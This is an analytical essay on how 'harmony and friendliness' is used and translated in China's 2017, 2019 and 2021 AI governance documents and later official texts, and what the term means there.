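# Harmony in China's New Generation AI Governance Documents

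## What are these documents, and what does "harmony" mean in Chinese politics?

"Harmony and friendliness" (和谐友好, *hexie youhao*) is the first of eight principles for governing artificial intelligence that a Chinese expert committee published on 17 June 2019. The other seven are fairness, inclusion, privacy, safety and controllability, shared responsibility, open collaboration, and "agile governance", which means spotting risks early and adjusting how AI is governed as the technology develops. *China issues 8 principles for AI governance* (Liu, 2019), published by the state broadcaster CGTN, notes that some of the eight resemble principles proposed by universities and other institutions around the world.

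"Harmony" is harder to interpret. The Chinese word, *hexie* (和谐), can name an ethical ideal in which people who differ get along without becoming alike. It can also mean a demand for quiet, and Chinese internet users have long joked that a censor "harmonizes" a post by deleting it. The committee wrote of harmony between humans and machines but did not define the word. To work out what it means, a reader needs to know who wrote these documents, whom they bind, and how the word had already been used in Chinese politics.

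### Three documents and their legal force

The oldest of the three main documents is the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (the 2017 Plan). The State Council, China's cabinet, completed it on 8 July 2017 and released it on 20 July. It is a national strategy with targets up to 2030, by which time China is to be the world's main centre of AI innovation. Most of it concerns research, industry, talent and money. A smaller part covers ethics and has its own timetable. The State Council wanted ethical norms for some areas by 2020, a first set of AI laws and regulations by 2025, and a more complete system by 2030 (Creemers, Webster and colleagues, 2017, *Full Translation*).

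The Governance Principles for New Generation AI (the 2019 Principles) came two years later, with the subtitle "Developing Responsible Artificial Intelligence". They consist of a preamble and eight short paragraphs, and their stated purpose is to coordinate the development of AI with its governance. The same committee published the Ethical Norms for New Generation AI (the 2021 Norms) on 25 September 2021. These are longer and look more like a regulation, with 25 articles in six chapters. They set out six basic requirements and 18 specific ones for people who manage, develop, supply or use AI. "Manage" here includes making policy, so the Norms also address government. In the text on the Ministry of Science and Technology's website, *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2021), the committee presents the Norms as a way to carry out the 2017 Plan and spell out the 2019 Principles in detail.

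So the later documents derive from the earlier ones, but the three differ a great deal in force. The cover notice of the State Council's *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) tells all provincial-level governments, all ministries and all institutions directly under the State Council to "please carefully implement" the plan. This is an instruction from a superior to subordinates, though the phrase sounds mild in English. The plan's last part backs the instruction with supervision of the departments by a high-level group on science and technology reform, annual and phased implementation plans, and annual and mid-term assessments.

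This makes the 2017 Plan binding inside the government, but it isn't a statute, and much of it reads as aspiration. Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017), in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, compare it to a wish list for Santa, but stress that officials spend real political capital on drafting such a text and will put considerable resources into carrying it out. They also think that several phrases are there "to soothe ruffled feathers within a complex bureaucracy" and have no policy purpose. A word in these documents may therefore appear because someone meant something precise by it, or only because nobody objected to it.

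The 2019 Principles and the 2021 Norms are not binding. Shen and Liu's *China's Normative Systems for Responsible AI* classes the Principles as soft law, which it says has "no mandatory effect", unlike hard law, which the national legislature makes and everyone must follow. The Norms contain commands and prohibitions, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes alongside its translation, *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), that the text specifies no enforcement or punishments. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, lists the Norms as "Non-binding" in its policy database entry *Ethical Norms for New Generation AI*. Article 23 leaves interpretation of the Norms to the committee that wrote them, but nothing in the text lets that committee fine a company or withdraw a product.

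Soft law can still change behaviour. According to Shen and Liu, companies may adopt the rules voluntarily, parties may cite them in contracts, industries may police themselves, and public opinion and competition may add pressure. Article 24 of the Norms supports one of these routes directly by allowing government departments, companies, universities and associations to write more specific rules based on the text. There is a little evidence that this had already happened with the Principles. In June 2020 the committee's chairman said that more AI companies had issued internal management policies based on them, but wanted firms to do more, especially on privacy, according to Yicai Global's *China's AI Principles Have Met With Initial Success, National Committee's Head Says*. This supports a modest conclusion at most, because the chairman was responsible for the Principles and the claim comes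 without a count of companies.

### The Committee

The National New Generation AI Governance Expert Committee (the Committee) produced the second and third documents. English sources translate its name in several ways, including "National Governance Committee for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence" and "Committee on Professional Governance".

The Committee grew out of the 2017 Plan. The State Council ordered the Ministry of Science and Technology to house a new office that would move the plan forward. According to Murphy's *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee*, that office, usually called the Promotion Office, began work in November 2017 with representatives of 15 ministries and commissions. It set up the Committee in early 2019. Liu dates this to February. Shen and Liu's chapter gives March, as does New America's *Translation*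 (2019), an English version of the Principles with an introduction, which relies on the Committee's chairman. The dates may differ because the office decided to create the Committee at its work conference on 15 February 2019 and the group formed some weeks later.

The chairman is Xue Lan, then dean of Schwarzman College at Tsinghua University in Beijing. New America lists six other members:

- Li Renhan, Shanghai University
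- Huang Tiejun, Peking University
- Gao Qiqi, East China University of Political Science and Law
- Zeng Yi, Chinese Academy of Sciences
- Zhou Bowen, of the online retailer JD.com
- Yin Qi, of Megvii, a company known for facial recognition

Five of the seven were academics and two came from companies that build or use AI. Shen and Liu say the ministry invited scholars from public administration, computer science and ethics, among other fields. Nobody on the list represented a security agency, a Party department, a consumer group or a trade union. Xue also sat on the Strategic Advisory Committee, a separate body that the ministry created in 2017 to advise on AI projects. Most of its 27 members were scientists.

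The fullest account of how the Committee worked is one sentence in the preface to the Chinese text, the National Governance Committee for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence's *新一代人工智能治理原则* (2019). The Committee collected suggestions online, its experts discussed drafts repeatedly, and it consulted various parties. The preface calls the result a broad consensus. One named outside contributor is the investor and AI scientist Kai-Fu Lee, who reportedly sent written recommendations to the first meeting. The process took about four months, while other Chinese groups were writing similar texts. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released its own principles on 28 May 2019, and an industry alliance released a draft pledge on 31 May. The preface doesn't record which suggestions the Committee accepted or rejected, so the drafting history doesn't show why harmony came first. For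 the 2021 Norms, the ministry describes a similar process of research on specific topics, drafting and consultation.

It seems fair to treat both the Principles and the 2021 Norms as expert advice that the ministry sponsored and endorsed, with less authority than law but more than the opinion of seven people. The Committee released the Principles "in its own name", as Shen and Liu put it, which keeps them at some distance from the government. But in October 2019 the vice-minister Li Meng told a conference in Beijing that the creation of the Committee and the release of the Principles showed China's basic attitude towards developing responsible AI, according to Huanqiu's *2019北京智源大会在京开幕* (2019). Zhang's *Principles set to regulate AI research, applications* (2019), published in the state newspaper *China Daily*, cited experts who expected the Principles to guide lawmakers as well as scientists.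 Xue took a similar view of the Norms in an interview on Schwarzman College's *薛澜*, a page about the chairman. Xue said that they give companies a fairly clear standard and government departments a useful one, and compared innovation and governance to two wheels that must turn together.

Some of the members have also stayed influential. Xue and Zeng are among the leaders of the Chinese AI safety institute founded in June 2025, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) from MIRI, a US institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI.

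### The uses of *hexie*

The oldest sense comes from Confucian philosophy. According to book 13 of the *Analects*, the collection of sayings attributed to Confucius, the gentleman seeks harmony without sameness, while the small-minded person seeks sameness without harmony. The Chinese phrase for "harmony without sameness", 和而不同, is still a common expression. Its word for harmony is *he* (和), the first character of the modern word *hexie*.

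A story in the *Zuo zhuan*, an ancient chronicle, shows what the distinction between harmony and sameness meant in government. A duke remarks that one courtier is in perfect harmony with him. The minister Yan Ying replies that this is only sameness, because the courtier approves whatever the duke approves. He compares harmony to a soup, which needs fire, water, vinegar, salt and meat, and says nobody would want to eat water seasoned with water. A good minister therefore points out what is wrong in a plan that the ruler likes. Harmony in this sense requires disagreement, or at least makes room for it. But the classical ideal was not simply a defence of open dissent, since the disagreement is between a ruler and an adviser, and Yan Ying promises that the result will be good government and a people with no wish to quarrel.

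*Hexie* became a political slogan under Hu Jintao, who led the Communist Party from 2002 to 2012. The China Media Project, which studies Chinese political language, dates the leadership's emphasis on a "harmonious society" (和谐社会) to 2004 and links it to the aim of resolving "contradictions", the Party's term for tensions in society. In October 2006 the Party's Central Committee turned the slogan into a programme with a resolution on building a "socialist harmonious society". The resolution calls social harmony an essential attribute of Chinese socialism. It also acknowledges many problems, including the gap between city and countryside, unequal incomes, and trouble with jobs, schools, health care and housing.

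Much of the programme was social policy, and it described the harmonious society in terms that many people outside China would accept: democracy and the rule of law, fairness and justice, honesty and friendship, vitality, stability and order, and harmony between humans and nature. Stability and order is only one of these six aims, and it can conflict with the others, for instance when people protest in public against an unfair local decision. An official could justify either correcting the decision or silencing the protest as a way to pursue harmony.

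Censorship remained a main tool for keeping the regime stable during the Hu years, the China Media Project notes, and soon after the slogan appeared, internet users began saying "to be harmonized" (被和谐, *bei hexie*) when someone had deleted their posts. Part of the joke is grammatical, because *bei* marks the person on the receiving end of an action, so harmony becomes something that others do to you. When platforms started to filter the word *hexie* itself, users switched to "river crab" (河蟹, *hexie*), which differs only in tone. China Digital Times' *River crab* adds that a crab was already slang for a bully, and that the term also became a verb, so a censored writer could complain of having been "river-crabbed". This wordplay shows that by the time the Committee chose the word, many Chinese readers could hear it as a euphemism, though it doesn't show what officials mean by harmony.

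The slogan faded after Hu left office, but the word kept its official standing. At the Party congress of November 2012, Hu's last as leader, the Party included harmony among twelve "core socialist values". The Party divides these into goals for the nation, for society and for the individual, and harmony is a national goal, along with prosperity, democracy and civility. The values for individuals include friendliness, although the Party's word is *youshan* (友善) and the Committee's is *youhao* (友好). In March 2018, fifteen months before the Committee published its Principles, the legislature amended China's constitution. Under the amended article on public morality, the state promotes the core socialist values, and the preamble now describes China's goal as becoming a prosperous, democratic, civilized, harmonious and beautiful country.

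## What does "harmony and friendliness" say in the 2019 Principles?

In the text of the National Governance Committee for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence, the first principle is one long Chinese sentence. Its subject is "the development of AI", followed by three clauses that each use the word "should" (应). The first clause gives a goal, the second gives standards, and the third sets out premises and then prohibitions. No clause mentions developers. They are covered only by the preamble, which addresses all parties connected with AI development, so readers have to infer what the sentence requires of someone who builds a system.

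### The sentence, clause by clause

Under this principle, AI development should take "increasing the common well-being of humanity" as its goal (以增进人类共同福祉为目标). A developer should then be able to explain how a system benefits people other than the paying customer. The word "common" (共同) suggests that gains for one company or one country aren't enough. But the Committee didn't say how to measure well-being, or how to judge a system that helps many people a little and harms a few a lot.

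Next, AI development should "accord with humanity's values, ethics and morality" (符合人类的价值观和伦理道德), "promote human-machine harmony" (促进人机和谐) and "serve the progress of human civilization" (服务人类文明进步). It is fairly easy to judge whether a product violates human values when it involves fraud or cruelty, but hard where societies disagree. The Committee referred here to humanity's values rather than the Party's core socialist values, although harmony is one of those too. The civilization standard is so broad that almost any company could use it to defend almost any product.

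The word *hexie* ("harmony") occurs only twice in the Principles, in the title of the first principle and in the phrase "human-machine harmony". The Committee defined neither harmony nor friendliness, and friendliness doesn't recur in the sentence containing that phrase. Since 人机 means "person" and "machine", the phrase concerns how people get on with machines, not how citizens get on with each other or with the state. It might require developers to build machines that suit their operators, such as a car that warns its driver in time to react. Or it might mean dividing work so that people keep decent jobs, or preparing to live alongside much more capable machines. The preamble gives a small hint, because it lists "human-machine coordination" (人机协同) among the features of AI's new stage. The Committee was describing what AI already does, and "harmony" presumably adds that the coordination should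 go well for the people involved.

The relationship is unequal. The sentence uses "humanity" (人类) four times, referring to its well-being, values, civilization and rights, and includes nothing for the machine's benefit. So any adjusting has to be done on the machine's side, which in practice means by the people who design it.

The last clause opens by making "safeguarding societal security" (保障社会安全) and "respecting the rights and interests of humanity" (尊重人类权益) the "premise" (前提) of AI development. On the natural reading, a developer must meet these two conditions before pursuing the goal, and can't excuse a dangerous system by pointing to its benefits. The word 安全 covers both safety and security, so the first condition could apply to a self-driving car that hits pedestrians as well as to a tool for organised fraud. The two conditions can conflict. For example, a city's facial recognition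 system might help police find a kidnapper but also track everyone who walks past the camera. Societal security comes first in the clause, but word order is weak evidence of priority, and the Committee gave no rule for resolving such a conflict.

The sentence ends with 避免误用，禁止滥用、恶用, which means "avoid misuse, prohibit abuse and malicious use". The first kind of bad use happens by mistake (误), the second is excessive or indiscriminate (滥), and the third is evil (恶). The change from "avoid" to "prohibit" makes sense because nobody can prohibit an honest mistake. A hospital might mistakenly use a diagnostic tool on patients unlike those in the tool's training data, and a developer can reduce such mistakes by testing, warning users and limiting what the product does. Using a cloned voice in a telephone scam is plainly malicious. The Principles contain no examples, but *Building Ethical AI for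 the Human-AI Symbiotic Society* (Zeng, 2020), a Committee member's slides for a forum in November 2020, puts facial and emotion recognition in classrooms under the heading "Abuse of AI".

### Two English versions

Two English versions were available from the day of release. New America published one by DigiChina, a project that translates Chinese technology policy. The *China Daily* website published the other, *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2019), under the name of the National Governance Committee for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence.

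| Chinese | Literal sense | DigiChina | China Daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| 和谐友好 | harmony and friendliness | "Harmony and friendliness" | "Harmony and Human-friendly" |
| 人类共同福祉 | common well-being of humanity | "common well-being of humanity" | "well-being of humankind" |
| 人机和谐 | human-machine harmony | "human-machine harmony" | "human-machine harmony" |
| 社会安全 | societal security or safety | "societal security" | "social security" |
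| 人类权益 | rights and interests of humanity | "human rights" | "human rights" |
| 避免误用，禁止滥用、恶用 | avoid misuse, prohibit abuse and malicious use | "avoid misuse, and prohibit abuse and malicious application" | "prevent misuse, abuse and evil use" |

The *China Daily* version is the looser of the two. It omits the word "common" and uses one verb for all three kinds of misuse. It is also loose in the sixth principle, where illegal uses of AI are "strictly prohibited", although the Chinese verb is "guard against" (防范).

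The "human" in "human-friendly" is not in the Chinese title. Adding it is a reasonable guess, because the Committee's only other use of *youhao* ("friendly") is in the third principle's "environment-friendly" (环境友好), and the title could well mean "friendly to people" in the same way. But the Chinese word alone could also describe friendliness between people or between countries. *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), an entry in AGORA's database of AI policy documents, summarises the eight principles with the phrase "amicable cooperation", which may combine the first principle with the seventh. Officials have also continued to use the word in different ways. In March 2026 the former vice-minister Li Meng called for AI that is friendly to employment, to the environment and to the whole globe, and also for "human-machine friendly" AI (人机友好型), according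 to the China Development Research Foundation's record of the forum. Li presented human-machine friendly AI as a way to move from anxiety about artificial general intelligence towards humans and machines evolving together.

"Social security" is misleading because in ordinary English it means pensions and benefits, for which the Chinese term is 社会保障, and nothing in the first principle concerns welfare payments. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative*, the official English text of the 2023 Initiative, also has "social security" for the Chinese words used in the first principle. DigiChina's "societal security" is clumsy but less likely to mislead.

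### How much hangs on 人类权益?

Both translations render 人类权益 as "human rights". The usual Chinese term for human rights is 人权, which the Committee used two years later but not here. 权益 combines "rights" with "interests", and 人类 means humankind, so a strict reader could conclude that the phrase protects humankind as a whole rather than each person. This would matter in practice, because a government can argue that mass surveillance serves the interests of humanity on balance, but it is harder to reconcile mass surveillance with a right that each individual holds.

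The best evidence that the difference is real comes from the 2023 Initiative. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs repeated both premises of the 2019 Principles character for character in its Chinese text. In the English version, written for foreign governments, it used the literal translation "the rights and interests of humanity", so "human rights" was not the only natural translation.

Evidence closer to the drafters points the opposite way. The *China Daily* version carries the Committee's name, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2019), whose Institute of Automation employs Zeng, reposted it with "human rights" intact. Both halves of the phrase also appear elsewhere in the Chinese text, in passages about particular people. In the second principle, the Committee asked developers to protect the 权益 of stakeholders. In the sixth, it wanted those who apply AI to ensure "humanity's right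 to know" (人类知情权) and to give notice of possible risks. Only individual people can receive a notice about a product, so 人类 in this document need not mean a collective that outranks its members.

On this evidence, 人类权益 is a vaguer commitment than 人权, and the English wording makes the first principle look closer to international human rights law than the Chinese does. The choice of noun alone doesn't show that the Committee deliberately left out human rights. An early draft with 人权 crossed out would show this, but the Committee mentions nothing like that in its short account of the drafting.

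### What is left for harmony to cover

A Chinese reader who remembered Hu Jintao's "harmonious society" might expect "harmony" to cover several topics that the Principles place elsewhere. The Committee put bias, discrimination and equal opportunity in the second principle, and green development, regional gaps, the digital divide and data monopolies in the third. It did not use the word *hexie* for any of them.

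Privacy has the fourth principle to itself, including each individual's right to know and to choose and a way of revoking permission to use personal data. Under the fifth, AI systems should become more transparent, explainable, reliable and controllable, until people can audit, supervise, trace and trust them. Accountability belongs to the sixth principle and international cooperation to the seventh. Even the prospect of far more capable machines falls mainly under the eighth, in which the Committee called for continuing research on the risks of "more advanced AI", so that AI always develops in a direction that benefits humanity. (DigiChina has "society" in that phrase, but the Chinese word is again 人类.)

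The Committee didn't explain whether the first principle is a heading for the other seven or a separate duty. If it is a heading, a developer who satisfies the other seven has presumably satisfied it too. If it is a separate duty, it should be possible for a system to satisfy the other seven and still fail on harmony.

Zeng's slides contain a possible example, although Zeng doesn't connect it with the first principle. Chinese food delivery platforms were using software to plan their riders' work. Zeng describes its logic as assuming that if other riders can deliver faster, so can you, and you lose money if you don't. Riders who try to keep up may break traffic rules and die, and the software doesn't understand what that means. Such a system could treat all riders alike, protect their data and stay fully under the company's control, yet the relation between rider and machine would still be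 bad. The second principle's protection of stakeholders probably covers riders too, but in a case like this human-machine harmony could add something the other principles don't, if someone specified what it requires.

Engineers have several formal tests for fairness but none for harmony. In *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China*, Wu, Huang and Gong (2020) survey several definitions of fairness. One requires an algorithm to give different groups the same probability of a given decision, and another requires similar decisions for similar individuals. The three researchers, including Committee member Huang Tiejun, concede that some definitions are incompatible and that nobody agrees on the best one.

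The same survey lists five widely shared principles: privacy, safety, transparency, accountability and fairness. Harmony isn't among them. This is only weak evidence of what Huang thought of harmony, because the list comes from other researchers, who published a keyword analysis of more than 20 proposals in 2018, before the Committee existed.

### What the drafters said about it

The drafters hardly discussed the first principle in public. At the launch, Xue Lan told Liu that lax regulation did not explain China's fast progress in AI, and Li Renhan talked about the sources of that progress. In Zhang's article the next day, Xue worried about deepfakes and data privacy, Zeng wanted more ethics education for developers, and Li thought regulators should steer AI while leaving it room to grow. None of them explained harmony. In a television report on the launch, Liu (2019) highlighted fairness,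 privacy, and "security and control" from the eight principles, but not harmony and friendliness, which is listed first.

Zeng came closest to an explanation when he told Liu that many companies were developing "human-centric" AI, but China would like to promote "the harmony between the human and ecology". This doesn't fit the first principle well, because that principle is strongly human-centric, naming humanity four times in one sentence, and ecology appears only in the preamble and the third principle. Zeng may have been describing the Principles as a whole, or his own outlook.

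Zeng's 2020 slides make the second possibility more likely. He traces harmony back to Confucius and extends it from self, family and governments to races and countries, and then to "Human and AI". He compares it with the Japanese *wa*, under which members of a group put the community before their personal interests, and with the African idea of *ubuntu*, "I am because we are". The slides also include the motto "Be in Harmony, yet be different!", which recalls the Confucian phrase about harmony without sameness. Zeng distinguishes between views of AI as a tool, as a partner, and as a competitor or enemy, and appears to link the hostile view to most Western countries.

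This idea is fuller and more attractive than anything in the Committee's sentence, and it leaves room for disagreement. But it is one member's view, from seventeen months later. Zeng also has a slide that sorts visions of AI. It places "NGCNAI", apparently the Committee, under "AI for Sustainable Development" and lists "Harmonious AI" as a separate school of thought. So even he may not have regarded the 2019 Principles as a statement of harmonious AI.

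### Two other texts of the same season

Zeng had already led the drafting of another set of principles that spring, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019). The academy unveiled them on 25 May and posted them online three days later. The word "harmony" appears only in the title of one of the fifteen principles, "Harmony and Cooperation", near the end. The text under that title is about cooperating across disciplines, sectors and regions to avoid a "malicious AI race" and share experience of governance. Harmony there is a relation between the people and institutions that govern AI. The Committee's text covers this kind of cooperation in its seventh principle and uses "harmony" for a relation between people and machines.

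The Beijing text offers a loose gloss, "Optimizing Symbiosis", which Zeng's slides repeat beside the word "harmony". A fuller definition appears in a later draft on the same website, *Ethical Principles and Guidelines for Digital Technology* (2023). Under "Harmony and symbiosis", it describes life, the environment and ecosystems as an organic whole on which human well-being depends, and makes their healthy development an aim of digital technology. This is quite different from human-machine harmony and close to what Zeng said at the 2019 launch. It is also close to his hope, which China Daily reported when the Beijing text came out, for AI "beneficial to both humanity and nature".

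In the Beijing text, the closest counterpart to the Committee's first principle is "For Humanity". Both call for AI that serves humanity and conforms to human values, but "For Humanity" also demands respect for "privacy, dignity, freedom, autonomy, and rights".

The word "harmony" does not appear in New America's translation of the 18-article draft pledge from China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, whose leading members include Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei. The first article, "Human-oriented", upholds human freedom and dignity and warns against AI "weakening and replacing humanity's position". The fifth requires that humans be able to supervise a system and take over from it promptly. The alliance thus treated the relation between people and machines as a matter of rank and control. This approach is less generous than harmony but easier to check, since a tester can determine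 whether an operator is able to take over.

Freedom and dignity appear in both of these texts but not in the Committee's eight principles. This contrast is firmer than the one between 人类权益 and 人权 because it doesn't depend on how one translates a compound noun. It is also firmer because Zeng had led the drafting of a text containing both words only weeks earlier. The Committee may have left them out to keep its paragraphs short, though the alliance fitted both into a single sentence.

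## Where did the term come from, and what became of it?

The Committee did not get the word "harmony" from the 2017 Plan, because 和谐 doesn't occur anywhere in the State Council's Chinese text. Harmony had been a core socialist value for more than four years by then, and the drafters could easily have mentioned it. The plan refers to human-machine collaboration where the 2019 Principles refer to human-machine harmony, and to social stability where a reader who remembered Hu Jintao might expect social harmony.

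### Collaboration and stability in the 2017 Plan

The plan's usual term for people and machines working together is 人机协同, which occurs eight times and which translators render as human-machine "collaboration" or "coordination". The State Council listed it among the features of AI's new stage, expected it to become a mainstream way of producing goods and services, and wanted it in surgical robots and in systems for diagnosis and treatment. The research agenda goes further and includes shared driving between a person and a car, and the "symbiosis" (共生) of human and machine intelligence. Nearly all of these uses concern performance, so a surgeon and a robot collaborate well if the operation succeeds, even if the surgeon's job has become worse.

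Ethics appears only later, among the supporting measures, where the State Council called for a "multi-level" structure of ethical judgement and an ethical framework for human-machine collaboration (人机协作的伦理框架) but defined neither. In the same paragraph it asked for a code of conduct for people who design AI products. It also called for international work on "robot alienation" (机器人异化), which presumably means robots that turn against their makers or their purpose.

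The first of the 2019 Principles looks like a partial answer to the request for a framework. The Committee kept 人机协同 in its preamble but used 人机和谐 in the principle itself, a term that has the same first two characters and names a goal. This interpretation fits well, but the evidence is circumstantial because none of the drafters explained the choice.

The passage on social stability is in the plan's opening part, in a paragraph about the opportunities AI brings for "social construction", roughly what other governments call social policy. The paragraph starts with an ageing population and better public services in education, medicine and the courts. It then describes what AI can do for the authorities, including sensing, predicting and giving early warning of major developments in infrastructure and in the safe running of society. AI can also keep up with "group cognition and psychological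 changes", in the translation by Creemers and colleagues, and decide and react without waiting for events. The State Council expected this to improve "social governance" markedly, and called AI's role in maintaining social stability "irreplaceable".

"Group cognition" (群体认知) means roughly what large numbers of people are thinking. It would include panic during a flood or anger at a local government. The State Council didn't say how a system would detect such thinking, or which kinds should prompt a reaction. The document's next paragraph mentions social stability again, as something AI could damage by changing employment, upsetting law and ethics, or invading privacy. So the State Council saw AI both as a tool for keeping society stable and as a possible cause of instability.

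Some of the tools appear later in the plan. The State Council wanted products for policing, counter-terrorism and managing public order that combine sensors, video analysis and biometric identification, and it encouraged neighbourhoods and cities to set up demonstration zones. The same subsection covers food safety and natural disasters. A separate subsection, on "sharing and mutual trust" in social life, comes closest to addressing harmony between citizens. Its proposals include digital assistants that respond to people's emotions and a new social credit system, partly based on blockchain, to reduce the costs and risks of dealing with other people.

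The wording of the 2019 principle gives little support for reading "harmony" as a politer word for the "stability" of the 2017 Plan. The Committee attached harmony to machines and didn't repeat the phrase "social stability". The two texts do share the term 社会安全 (societal security), which appears in the plan's stability passage and is the first of the two premises in the 2019 principle. That premise is therefore the place to start looking for the 2017 Plan's concern with order.

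### An older engineering term

Chinese computer scientists were using "human-machine harmony" long before the Committee existed. Liu Kejun's *Thinking on man-machine interaction* (2005), published in a journal of computer applications, traced a development from the man-machine interface, through man-machine interaction, to the "man-machine harmonious environment" (人机和谐环境), whose first four characters are the Committee's phrase. The article also proposed priorities for building such environments in China.

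The term also has its own conference series, the Joint Conference on Harmonious Human Machine Environment (和谐人机环境联合会议). 中国计算机学会's *HHME 2015 大会日程* (2015) is the programme of the eleventh conference, held in Liaoning province in September 2015. The organisers were mostly specialist groups for multimedia, human-computer interaction and pervasive computing (building computers into everyday surroundings). The fourteenth conference drew more than 300 experts to its opening, according to Tianjin University's *The 14th Joint Conference on Harmonious Human Machine Environment* (2018). It took place nine months before the Committee published its Principles. The China Computer Federation's page *The 2nd China Conference on Human-Machine Collaborative Computing* (2026) announced the twenty-second conference for August 2026 under the motto "Harmony between Humans and Machines".

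Engineers in this field treat harmony as a design problem. They work on interfaces, sensors and wearable devices, so by a harmonious environment they presumably mean one where people can use computers easily and naturally. This supports the modest reading of the 2019 phrase, that developers should build machines that suit their operators. Several members of the Committee were computer scientists and had probably come across the expression, though none has cited it as a source.

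The engineering use may have been political too. If the conference has met every year, it began in 2005, the year of Liu Kejun's article and one year after the leadership started promoting a "harmonious society", so engineers may have borrowed a fashionable adjective. But Liu was already describing the history of the harmonious environment in that article, which suggests that the idea was older than the slogan. Either way, the phrase was an ordinary technical term by 2019, and the Committee could have chosen it without thinking of Hu Jintao.

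### The 2021 Norms

In 2021 the National Governance Committee for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence rewrote its first principle and removed "harmony" from that principle's title. The word (和谐) appears twice in the Chinese text of the Committee's Norms, as it did in the 2019 document, but in less prominent positions.

The first is Article 1, which gives the purpose of the Norms as building ethics into the whole life cycle of AI and promoting "fairness, justice, harmony, and security", in CSET's translation. The article doesn't specify harmony between humans and machines, so the word could also cover relations between people. It then lists problems to avoid: bias, discrimination, and leaks of private and other information. Bias and discrimination are failures of fairness and justice, and leaks are failures of security, but no listed problem corresponds to harmony, so the list doesn't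 clarify what the word means.

The second is in Article 3, which sets out the six basic requirements. Fairness and justice have their own requirement, and privacy and security share another, but harmony has become a phrase within the first requirement, "advancement of human welfare", where the Committee called for "human-machine harmony and friendliness" (人机和谐友好).

The new phrase helps clarify the ambiguous "friendliness" in the old title. The Committee combined the title with the phrase from the body, so that "human-machine" modifies both "harmony" and "friendliness". This is good evidence of how the Committee understood its own title by then, though its understanding may have changed over the two years in between.

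The wording around harmony changed more than the phrase itself:

| Subject | First principle, 2019 | Article 3, first requirement, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Rights | "rights and interests of humanity" (人类权益) | "human rights" (人权) and humanity's fundamental interests |
| Values | values of humanity | shared values of humanity |
| Ethics | ethics and morality of humanity | ethics and morality of the country or region |
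| Public interest | not mentioned | has priority |
| Societal security | a premise of AI development | not mentioned here |

The Committee made its commitment on rights clearer in the Norms by using the standard term for human rights and listing humanity's interests separately. This may be a correction of the 2019 text, or 人类权益 may have been shorthand for both all along. The Committee does not explain the change in the Norms. The Norms also include the words "freedom" and "dignity", which were missing in 2019, in an article about the use of power by those who manage AI.

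The change on ethics is bigger. In 2019 AI had to accord with the ethics of humanity, a single standard, at least in principle. In 2021 people working with AI must comply with "national or regional ethics", in CSET's translation. The Chinese, 国家或地区, is also the everyday phrase for "country or region", so the clause may only mean that a company should respect the morals of wherever its system is used. But even this mild reading replaces a universal standard with a local one. A health chatbot that answers teenagers' questions about contraception might serve their right to health and still offend local morality, and the Committee gave no rule for choosing between the two.

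Priority for the public interest (公共利益优先) comes immediately before the harmony phrase in the same sentence. The text doesn't specify what the public interest takes priority over. Company profits are the obvious candidate, but the wording could also cover an individual's objection to a system that officials consider useful. This ambiguity in the 2021 text replaces a similar one from 2019, when readers had to decide how societal security related to rights. The 2021 text moves the security of the state and the public to a list of prohibitions in Article 20.

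The fourth requirement gives more detail on how people and machines should interact. People must keep full power to make their own decisions. They may refuse an AI service, and they may leave an interaction or stop a system at any time, so that AI always remains under human control. Unlike harmony, these are conditions a tester could check. They also limit what harmony can mean, because the Norms give a person the right to switch off an irritating machine, even one designed to fit in smoothly.

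### After 2021

The old title, "harmony and friendliness", reappeared in August 2022, when legislators in Shenzhen, the technology centre next to Hong Kong, passed a regulation to promote the city's AI industry. Article 63 lists it first among eight principles for governing the industry. The list reproduces the eight titles of the 2019 Principles in their original order, even though the Committee had since revised them. The phrase has been part of binding local law since the regulation took effect on 1 November 2022. In practice this changes little, because none of the bans in Article 72 mentions harmony. They cover specific conduct, such as discriminating against users or endangering national security, and the article refers to other laws for the penalties.

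The 2023 Initiative shows more clearly what happened to the word at the national level. Its first point repeats much of the 2019 principle, with the common well-being of humanity as the goal, followed by societal security and the rights and interests of humanity as premises, and then the progress of human civilization. The 2019 sentence also had a clause about humanity's values, ethics and human-machine harmony between the goal and the premises. The Chinese text of the Initiative omits that clause and puts the whole point under the label "people-centered" (以人为本).

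The third point returns to values, listing humanity's common values as peace, development, equity, justice, democracy and freedom, and the eighth begins by putting ethics first. Malicious use also comes up again, in connection with terrorists and organised crime, but harmony does not. The closest the document comes to social harmony is in the second point, where the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs opposes using AI to interfere in other countries' "social systems and social order", treating order as something each state protects against outsiders.

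The ministry didn't explain the omission. It may have left the phrase out because the Initiative was meant for foreign governments and "human-machine harmony" is vague in English. It is less likely that officials were simply dropping Hu-era vocabulary, because "people-centered" had been a slogan of Hu's leadership too. "People-centered" was also already available, since the Committee had opened Article 3 of the Norms with it.

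Later international texts also leave harmony out of their principles. The Global AI Governance Action Plan from the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 names six aims and principles, including safety and fairness but not harmony. The chair's statement of the 2026 conference doesn't contain the word (央视新闻, *2026世界人工智能大会主席声明（全文）*, 2026). In English, its four principles are a "people-centered approach, AI for good, fairness and inclusiveness, and collaborative governance" (Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone, *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference*, 2026).

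The phrase "ensure that AI always remains under human control" (确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下) has lasted better than harmony. The Committee used it in 2021, and the same Chinese words appear in the 2023 Initiative and the chair's statement of 2026. Control and harmony can coexist, as they do in the Norms, but officials repeatedly chose control when they had to pick one idea about the relation between people and machines to present abroad.

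### The 2026 Measures

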